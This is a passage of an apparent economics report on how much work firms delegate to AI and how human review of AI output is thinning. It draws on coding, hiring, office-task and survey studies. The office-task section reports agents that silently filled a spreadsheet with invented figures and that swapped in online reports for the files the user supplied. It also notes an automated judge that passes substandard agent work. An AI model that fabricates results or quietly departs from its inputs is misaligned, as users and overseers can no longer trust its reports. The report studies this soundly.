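This gives firms a reason to cut oversight. If review is the bottleneck, a firm that already has the best coding agents can gain more by speeding up review than by upgrading its agents, and the quickest way to speed up review is to skip it. The firm could also hire more reviewers. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises companies to shrink their teams and move people to the late stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. That would relieve the bottleneck without removing any checks, although the firm would save less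 on wages.

The model cannot show which of these pays better. It assumes that AI output is either worthless without human review or needs no review at all. But if a firm drops review, its AI-written code will mostly work and occasionally fail, and the model leaves out the cost of those failures.

The elasticity of 0.25 is also a rough figure. Demirer and colleagues fitted two unknowns to the five autocomplete gains above the code-writing stage, and they describe the model as highly stylized. With Docker, the gains shrink much as they do with autocomplete, from 183% more lines to 23% more commits and 12% more releases. Human bottlenecks may limit the gains from any tool that leads people to write more code, whether or not it uses AI. Some of the decline may instead come from how the study measures it, which would make the bottleneck milder than the estimate suggests.

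### More apps, no more users

A release has little value to a firm if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new programs on four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps appeared on Apple's store each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. New Chrome extensions more than doubled, from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps partly reversed, and SourceForge showed little change.

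People did not use more software as a result. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The new apps may be worse than the old ones, or they may be just as good but go unnoticed because people have limited time for apps. The data do not show which explanation is right. If the second is, app publishing is another of the arms races that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A developer who publishes three apps instead of one has a better chance of a hit, but loses that advantage once every rival does the same.

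The marketplace data cover less than a year and a half of coding agents, and apps that become popular can take more than three months to find users. The data also leave out most software that businesses buy, including programs like the payroll program.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a company that sells online software to other businesses emailed its several hundred engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on how much AI they could use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

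In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. The figure changed little on the date of the emailed order and took another ten months to roughly double, reaching 44.3 in April 2026.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing developers whose AI use changed with coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In the strictest version of this comparison, which controls for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026.

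The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. But part of that apparent growth may not come from AI, because developers who produce more code for any reason also build up more AI use.

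He and colleagues found little sign that developers were inflating their numbers to hit the public target, for instance by splitting up their changes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features rose about as fast as the total or faster, and longer working time accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew fastest, to 2.6 times their earlier number. The researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. If the bugs were new, part of the doubled output is rework.

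AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, which fits the slowdown METR measured among experts on mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the whole reason for the difference. A company that depends on a twenty-year-old program has less to gain from AI.

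As developers used the tools more, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. If AI caused the entire rise in pull requests since early 2025, the company was paying about $37 in Claude Code fees for each extra one. That is cheap compared with an engineer's salary if the extra changes are useful. He and colleagues had no data on revenue or customers, so they could not tell whether the company became more competitive.

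### Output rose while human review thinned

By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. It had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing code, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company made up much of the difference with automated code review, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84% and overtook human review soon after the order. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

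Together, these figures imply that about 11 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 received no human review. For every 100 pull requests then, there were 310 in April 2026, and about 99 of those received no human review. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown ninefold.

The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% before the change to about 21% by the end. The share approved without comment was about 50% at both points, so nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews where someone had written something.

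No quality penalty has shown up so far. Reverts, in which developers undo a change that went wrong, stayed roughly flat as a share of all pull requests, falling slightly. In the two weeks after merging a pull request written by AI, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, once the researchers accounted for how busy each developer was.

These measures capture failures that someone notices quickly. They suggest that thinner human review did not sharply raise *R*, the cost of rework in the formula for a firm's edge. They provide almost no evidence about *p* and *L*, the chance and size of a rare disaster. For example, a security hole that an attacker finds two years later would not appear in the reverts or the two-week fixes. He et al. conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they note that their measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

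The result still counts against the expectation that markets will preserve human review. A company loosened its checks, its output rose, and its managers saw nothing go wrong. A rival's manager who heard this would have good reason to try the same. The company replaced the lost review with automated checking, one of the cheap kinds of oversight that Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to adopt. If the automated checks catch most of what people used to catch, the company has found a cheaper way to be careful. Researchers have only begun to test how good such tools are.

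The case also does not show that lighter review caused the higher output, because no team kept full human review while using the same AI. The delays do suggest that review was holding the company back. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to merging. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests across the company took 66 hours or more. The wait then shortened, mainly because more changes skipped substantive human review. Changes that still received it remained slower than before the rise in AI use.

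### Speed and code quality elsewhere

Other studies find that agents increase merged code. In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026), Suproteem Sarkar estimated that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. His data came from the company that sells Cursor, and merged pull requests do not measure whether customers got better software.

Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors when the company offered them command-line agents in early 2026. These agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, can carry out a series of steps with less supervision, so a study of the rollout comes closer than most to comparing more autonomy with less. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used engineers who never took up the agents to predict how much the first adopters would have merged without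 them. The first adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). A test with a false start date in October 2025 found no effect, as it should.

The gain lasted all four months of the study. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Engineers also merged more in weeks when they used the agents on more days, though they may have used them more in weeks with easier tasks. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure code quality. They work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents.

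The studies that did measure quality mostly found that it got worse. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier paper by He and co-authors, followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The projects sped up a great deal at first, but the gain had gone by the third month, while the damage to the code lasted. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), warnings from automatic fault-finding tools rose by 30%, and a score of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%. The harder code then slowed later work. For a firm, this would be the worst combination, since the damaged code would keep slowing its work for years after the initial gain had gone.

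The Microsoft gain did not fade over a similar period, perhaps because agents in 2026 were better than Cursor was in 2024 and 2025. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the difference. Averages over whole projects can fall as less enthusiastic developers start using a tool, even if the first users keep their gains. But nobody has checked whether the code at Microsoft became harder to follow, so its engineers could still slow down later.

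Another study of open-source projects, by Agarwal and co-authors, bears more directly on autonomy. It compared projects whose first AI tool was an autonomous agent with projects that already used AI in their code editors. The first group sped up a lot, but the second, which were moving from less autonomy to more, gained very little speed. In both groups, warnings rose by about 18% and the difficulty score by about 39%. This suggests that a firm whose developers already work with interactive AI would get messier code and almost no extra speed. Microsoft's 24% result, which came from newer tools and paid engineers, suggests the opposite, so the question remains open.

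Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed the same projects to test whether the way teams set up their agents mattered. Some teams keep written instructions for the AI alongside their code, such as coding standards and prohibited actions. Agents led to between 28% and 38% more commits whether or not a team had these files. Among projects that started with agents, however, the difficulty score rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Instructions are a way to control agents with very little effort, and most teams write theirs once and never change them. If they really halve the rise in difficulty without slowing anyone down, a firm loses nothing by using them. But teams that write instructions may also be more disciplined in other ways, and the researchers present their finding as a hypothesis to test.

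## Experiments that compare full delegation with shared work

The studies of software developers rarely varied how much people checked the AI while keeping the AI the same. In other kinds of work, researchers have come closer by giving the same task to people alone, to AI systems alone, and sometimes to the two together, then comparing the results.

### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. From March to June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. For the remaining 13,396, the applicant could choose,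 and most chose the AI.

The voice agent spoke to applicants by phone, told them it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. After both AI and human interviews, a human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to offer a job, so the firm delegated only the interview to the AI.

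| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

All three differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more people starting work. When the firm's recruiters were asked to predict the results, 48% expected candidates interviewed by the AI to have lower retention, and only 13% expected higher.

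Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own, so they may have been more lenient with its candidates. If so, the extra hires should have left sooner, but about 82% of the people who started work in each group were still there a month later. In the latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of those hired. A month is a short time to judge by, though, even in an industry with very high turnover.

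The AI seems to have done better because it was more thorough. Its median interview covered nine of the fourteen topics in the guide, against five for the recruiters, who often ended an interview early when an applicant looked unsuitable. Jabarian and Henkel also point to the AI's consistency. When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the difference between two applicants' records comes from who interviewed them. The gains appeared even though the AI system crashed in 7% of its interviews and another 5% ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI.

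Human review delayed offers after AI interviews because recruiters had to work through the record of an interview they had not held. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days with the AI and 2.58 days with a recruiter. The AI reached applicants a few hours sooner, which offset little of this delay. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

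Because a person made the hiring decision in every group, the experiment can't show whether that person improved the choice of hires or only delayed it. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG.

### When a reviewer makes the AI's work worse

Other experiments have tested whether a person with the final say improves on the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

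People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better alone, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46.

One of the experiments used the same design and kind of participants for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 69% of the time, so a firm would have done better to use the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

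A little arithmetic shows how a reviewer can do harm. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also overturns a share *s* of its right answers. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

On 100 hotel reviews, the AI gets 73 right. If people checking its answers fix 9 of the mistakes but change 13 right answers to wrong ones, the total falls to 69. Review raises accuracy only if the chance of overturning a wrong answer, *c*, is more than $a/(1-a)$ times the chance of overturning a right one, *s*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. That ratio is about 2.7 for an AI that is right 73% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. So as the AI improves, a reviewer who used to raise accuracy can start to lower it, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

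This seems to favor full delegation, but it assumes that all mistakes are equally costly. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and missing one of its errors costs 50 times as much as overturning a right answer. Before counting the reviewer's salary, review then saves money if *c*, the share of wrong answers the reviewer overturns, is more than about 0.4 times *s*, the share of right ones overturned. Even a reviewer who overturns right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones can therefore be worth having. At the payroll vendor, delaying a good update by a day costs little, while letting through a leak costs millions. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or quality, so they provide little evidence about work where some errors cost far more than others.

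Reviewers can also trust the AI so much that they approve its work without checking it, which leaves *c* and *s* both close to zero. They may even accept a wrong answer to a question they would have got right on their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors in which consultants with AI worked 25% faster on tasks within its abilities. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without AI. Giving reviewers more information does not reliably prevent such errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

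The experiments in the earlier meta-analysis mostly tested older AI systems that classify cases, and the effects varied enormously. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, again found that people with AI did better than people alone and worse than whichever of the two did better alone. It covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier meta-analysis.

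About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of answers. In the few experiments where people created something, such as a text or an image, people working with AI did better than the better of the two alone by an effect size of 0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that AI can do the routine parts of creative work while the person supplies the idea.

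In more than 95% of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. These showed a gain of 0.22, which is again too uncertain to rely on, but *AutoAnalysis* also links dividing the work to better results. PSG divided the work this way, with the AI asking the questions and the recruiter judging the answers.

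### Agents and people on the same office tasks

AI agents can now attempt whole office tasks, so it matters how long their work takes to check. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired three qualified freelancers for each of 16 tasks, including checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a company logo. They gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands.

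On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two versions of OpenHands cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Some of the failures were hard to see. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible, invented figures without saying so. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports its user had supplied, so it searched online for reports instead. To catch the invented figures, a reviewer has to go back to the bills, which means doing much of the work herself.

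The freelancers could also use AI, and about a quarter did. Those who used it for single steps, such as getting ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who had it do the entire task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging the result.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI assistance and automation, but it is weak. Judging by the percentages, only about twelve freelancers used AI, and about three of them automated the whole task. They also chose how to use it, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the less expert workers handed over everything. Such workers might have been slow anyway.

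The researchers also deliberately split a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed at a data analysis because it could not find the right files. When a person found the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a single demonstration, but finding the files took the person much less effort than searching a finished product for mistakes.

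### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on larger jobs. Its 240 projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis, and most were bought from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $632.60. An agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

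In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 that month, but the Center's later *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* repeats the 15.8% figure.

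Some of this sixfold rise may come from a better setup. For the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized their work and sent it back for revision. According to the Center, the critic improved the results, so automated checking is useful during a project.

The Center built an automated judge to decide whether to accept finished work, and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. It was too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.33%. If a client had relied on the judge, at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects they accepted would have been substandard.

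The judge can miss faults like those in one of GPT-5.5's projects. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. The agent delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude and misshapen model. Someone has to open the model in the right program to discover the problem. Today's agents are weak at operating such programs, so an AI judge is likely to miss the kinds of fault that an AI worker produces.

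A client also can't avoid the problem by delegating only small jobs, because the agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The agents could finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The Index does not test shared work. An agent scores zero for a rejected draft, even if a professional could make it acceptable in an hour. The scores may also overstate what agents can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to other people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They think even a high score would not mean that AI could do a digital job from end to end.

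### When handing over the whole task pays

A firm doesn't need an agent that usually succeeds. It can let the agent try first, check the result, and pay a person only if the agent has failed. This is cheaper than going straight to the person if

$$qH > A + V$$

where *q* is the agent's chance of success, *H* the price of having a person do the job, *A* the cost of the agent's attempt and *V* the cost of checking it.

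The average freelance project cost $632.60. With a 15.8% chance of success, an attempt by Fable 5 saves an expected $100. The Center allowed it up to $150 per project, so a firm that spent the full amount would lose about $50 per attempt, before paying anyone to check the work. Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50 and an expected saving of about $53, which leaves about $3 for checking. These figures are rough, since agents often stop short of the limit and a firm could choose projects that suit them, but they show how an agent can lose a firm money even when each attempt costs far less than a freelancer.

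Delegation looks more profitable for small office tasks. If an agent costs $2.39 and succeeds half the time at a job that a person does for $24.79, the firm saves money as long as checking costs less than about $10. Checking will easily stay below that if the reviewer can compare a total with a bank statement, but it may not if the reviewer has to reread every bill. If the firm skips the check, it saves the checking cost, *V*, but delivers the failures to its customers.

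The results of AI job interviews are unusually easy to check. A crashed call leaves an obviously incomplete transcript, and the firm can see within weeks whether the people it hired turned up and stayed. The interviews also follow a fixed list of topics and end in a simple decision. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles that firms fill in large numbers.

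The number of interviews matters because the firm has to recover the cost of setting up the system. In Jabarian and Henkel's rough estimates, an interview costs $2.48 with a human recruiter in a low-wage country and $1.30 with a cheap voice agent. At those prices, a firm recovers an assumed setup cost of $10,000 after 8,475 interviews. If the agent costs $3.03 per interview, the firm never recovers it. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs $6.37, a firm using the cheap agent recovers the setup cost after 1,972 interviews, which would take a payroll vendor that interviews 200 people a year about ten years. These estimates leave out the cost of slower review.

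A firm that interviews many applicants can also test whether the AI works well. PSG had tens of thousands of applicants, so it could detect a rise from 5.63% to 6.62% in the share who started work. A firm with 200 applicants would gain about two hires from the same improvement, and it could not tell whether they were due to luck. It would have to trust the vendor's claims or its own managers' impressions.

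There is less evidence for keeping a person at the most consequential step. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that when an AI makes better decisions than the available reviewers, removing the reviewers would raise average accuracy. The argument for keeping them is that some mistakes cost the firm far more than others. Interviewing an unsuitable candidate wastes a phone call, but making one an offer commits the firm to training and paying them, and a pattern of unfair rejections could lead to a lawsuit.

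This caution slows PSG's hiring. Good applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, and PSG's median AI-interviewed hire waited almost a week for a decision. A rival could let the AI make the offer on the same day and perhaps sign some of those people first. PSG's experiment was not designed to test whether they would be good hires, because a recruiter was behind every offer.

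## Failed pilots and surveys of company returns

The best-known statistic about companies' returns on AI, that 95% of their generative AI pilots fail, is not supported by its source. A pilot is a small trial of a tool before a company decides whether to adopt it. If the statistic were true, a cautious firm would have little to fear from rivals that adopted AI faster. It comes from a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group that started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it spread after Fortune (2025) covered the report that August. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who later criticized the report in detail, says the coverage contributed to a fall in technology shares. The report also contains almost no evidence about how much autonomy companies gave their AI.

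### What the NANDA report counted

For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all between January and June 2025. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but neither number appears in the report.

| Share of organizations that | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
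|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tools | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted them | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95% figure includes every organization outside the bottom right cell. As Wiblin points out, most of those organizations had never piloted a custom tool, so the figure is not a failure rate for pilots. Of the 20% of all organizations that had piloted one, a quarter succeeded. Among organizations that piloted general-purpose chatbots, four in five succeeded.

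The percentages count organizations, so even a quarter is not a success rate for pilots. A company that ran ten pilots and kept one tool would count as a success, although nine of its pilots had failed. The researchers asked interviewees how many pilots they had launched and how many had reached full scale, but report lacking precise data on the total number of projects. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of pilots failed.

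The sample is also tiny. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would mean two or three companies. If it was three, the confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. On the same assumptions, about ten companies had piloted a custom tool, and the confidence interval for their success rate runs from 11% to 60%.

Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. In the body of the report, a custom tool succeeded if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, a tool succeeded if it was deployed beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool that staff used every day and that slowly paid for itself could meet the second definition but not the first. In the executive summary, they claim that 95% of organizations are getting "zero return", which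 doesn't follow from either definition.

The researchers concede some of this. They call their figures "directionally accurate", note that organizations may have understood success differently, and accept that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

### The critics

Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the report never explains where the 95% comes from. He quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read it several times and found no support for the figure beyond the 5% for custom tools. Werbach wanted the group to release its data or retract the report. Smaller inconsistencies also weaken confidence in the report. Its summary lists real disruption in two of eight industries, but a later page lists seven of nine without it.

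Raynovich's own evidence is no better at showing how often AI produces a return. He cites a database of more than 130 cases in which companies claimed gains from AI, which he admits leans toward successes. Wiblin also overstates the evidence when he says that a quarter of custom tools quickly turned a profit. A tool could be counted in that quarter if its users said it raised productivity, whether or not it raised profits.

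Two months after the NANDA story, a Wharton report found that 75% of enterprises were already seeing positive returns on generative AI, according to *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025). The Wharton report used a different test of success. A small gain is a positive return but not a "marked and sustained" one, so a company could belong to both the 75% and the 95%.

Wiblin's most serious complaint is about the researchers' interests. By his account, two of them work at MIT on frameworks for AI agents, one manages agent products at Microsoft, and one founded a startup that develops agents. NANDA builds infrastructure that lets agents find and work with one another, and the report lists that infrastructure among the technologies that will decide which vendors succeed. These interests are a good reason to doubt the report's account of why pilots fail and what companies should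 do about it, though they don't make the survey numbers wrong.

### What the failed pilots had delegated

Challapally and colleagues blame tools that do not remember feedback, adapt to their users or fit the way people work. A corporate lawyer they interviewed worked for a firm that had spent $50,000 on software for analyzing contracts. She found its summaries rigid and used ChatGPT for her drafts instead. Her firm wasted its money, but it had bought the software to summarize contracts and had never let an AI system approve one.

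Failures of this kind involve no loss of oversight, so they cannot show what happens to firms that give it up. The researchers attribute the disappointing results to tools that were too limited, and they argue that companies should delegate more to AI. They recommend agents that remember earlier work, learn from it and run complex workflows by themselves.

They offer little evidence for the remedy they propose. They mention early experiments with agents that handle whole customer inquiries or approve routine transactions, but they give no results. Their other observations favor modest delegation. The tools that succeeded did narrow jobs such as summarizing calls, processing forms and writing repetitive code. In a grid that sorts purchasing tools by scope and difficulty, contract review is a fast win, while an AI that runs the entire purchasing process "fails".

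The largest savings in the report, $2 million to $10 million a year, came from ending contracts with outside firms that had handled customer service and documents. Companies saved this money by replacing people with AI, and the report does not describe who checked the AI's work afterwards.

### Larger surveys

Better surveys also find modest returns. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey used long-running business panels, three of them run by central banks. In the American and British panels, answers about sales and employment have tracked national statistics for years.

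Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% reported that it had no effect on their productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. If the 89% includes every firm that didn't use AI, then about 84% of the firms that used it saw no effect on productivity.

The average gain in productivity was 0.29%. This figure is rough because executives chose among five broad answers, and the researchers assigned each answer a number. They counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

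Most of this AI use was probably light. A firm counted as a user if it generated text with a chatbot, and the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Yotzov and colleagues note that their adoption data show whether a firm uses AI, not how intensively. Their results are evidence that light use has done little for most firms, but they don't show what heavy delegation would do.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Over the same year, the share of all respondents who said AI had contributed at all to profit (before interest and taxes) stayed at 37%.

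The flat profit figure rules out a dramatic and immediate payoff from agents, but not a moderate one. Large companies supplied only 36% of the respondents, so the rise of 13 percentage points in scaled agents among them is a rise of about 5 points in the whole sample. Even if every company that had newly scaled agents had also begun to profit from AI for the first time, the share profiting from AI would have risen only from 37% to 42%. Many of those companies were probably profiting from AI already, and a survey of this size could easily miss a rise of two or three points.

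McKinsey's 37% is also much higher than the 11% of executives who reported any effect on productivity to Yotzov and colleagues. This may be partly because the two surveys asked different questions. A company that uses AI to replace a $100,000 contract with an outside agency raises its profit but not its sales per employee. McKinsey's respondents were also more likely to work for companies that use AI, and they answered about half a year later.

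Eighty percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. McKinsey attributes the gap between this figure and the 37% to individual gains that companies have yet to turn into profit. Some of those gains may be imaginary, as they were for the developers in METR's first trial.

### Canceled projects and spent budgets

In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. That deadline is still more than a year away, and Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at the number. It did mention a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but it had asked them how much their organizations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had canceled.

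Gartner expects rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls to cause the cancellations. Only the last results directly from delegating with too few checks. Gartner also accuses many vendors of "agent washing", or selling ordinary chatbots and automation scripts as agents, and estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents have real ones. If so, many of the canceled projects will not have involved much autonomy. In the same announcement, Gartner predicts that agents will make at least 15% of everyday work decisions by 2028, so it does not expect cancellations to stop companies from delegating.

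Uber's AI costs quickly exceeded what its technology chief had expected. The company encouraged its engineers to use AI coding tools, especially Claude Code, and ranked them on internal leaderboards by how much they used. This target was even less closely tied to what customers received than the order to double merged pull requests at the software company He and colleagues studied, because an engineer could climb the rankings without finishing anything. *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton, 2026) reported that a few months into 2026, the technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, admitted that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already".

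*Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, could not yet connect the spending to more useful features for customers, though he said more might be getting shipped. Uber could not measure the return, so it was not necessarily zero. Angelo does not give the size of the budget, so Uber may have spent recklessly or just forecast badly.

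Uber is also a poor test of autonomy. Its chief executive said in May that autonomous agents wrote about 10% of the code its engineers committed. The other 90% came from developers working with interactive tools or without AI.

By August, Naga was reporting progress on costs. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools and reduced what it paid per token, partly by reusing stored prompts and changing its tools' default model. Naga did not say whether Uber's total computing use had risen or fallen. A lower price per token does not necessarily lower the bill. Rogelberg cites the consulting firm Bain, which found that token prices halved over a year while companies' use grew by 450%. Together,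 these figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

High spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean failure, though. In McKinsey's survey, the companies that earned the most from AI were about three times as likely as the rest to report that cost was limiting their use of coding agents. This may be because they had found more work worth giving to the agents. The formula for a firm's edge in the payroll example left out the cost of AI. A firm deciding how much autonomy to give AI would have to subtract that cost, since agents that work alone for hours use many more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

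### Are the returns just late?

Some economists expect AI to follow the same course as electricity, which paid off only after factories had reorganized. A company's measured productivity dips while it pays to retrain staff and rebuild its software, then climbs above its starting level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Computers also disappointed at first. In 1987, according to Fortune, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

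If the J-curve explains today's low returns, companies should now be paying to reorganize, but most don't seem to be. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that AI adoption at most firms was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions. They think revenue is probably lagging behind real gains, as it did with earlier technologies. But they also found that the typical firm had added little capital per worker, unlike in those earlier waves. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff without changing their jobs hasn't made a large investment, so it has little reason to expect a large delayed return.

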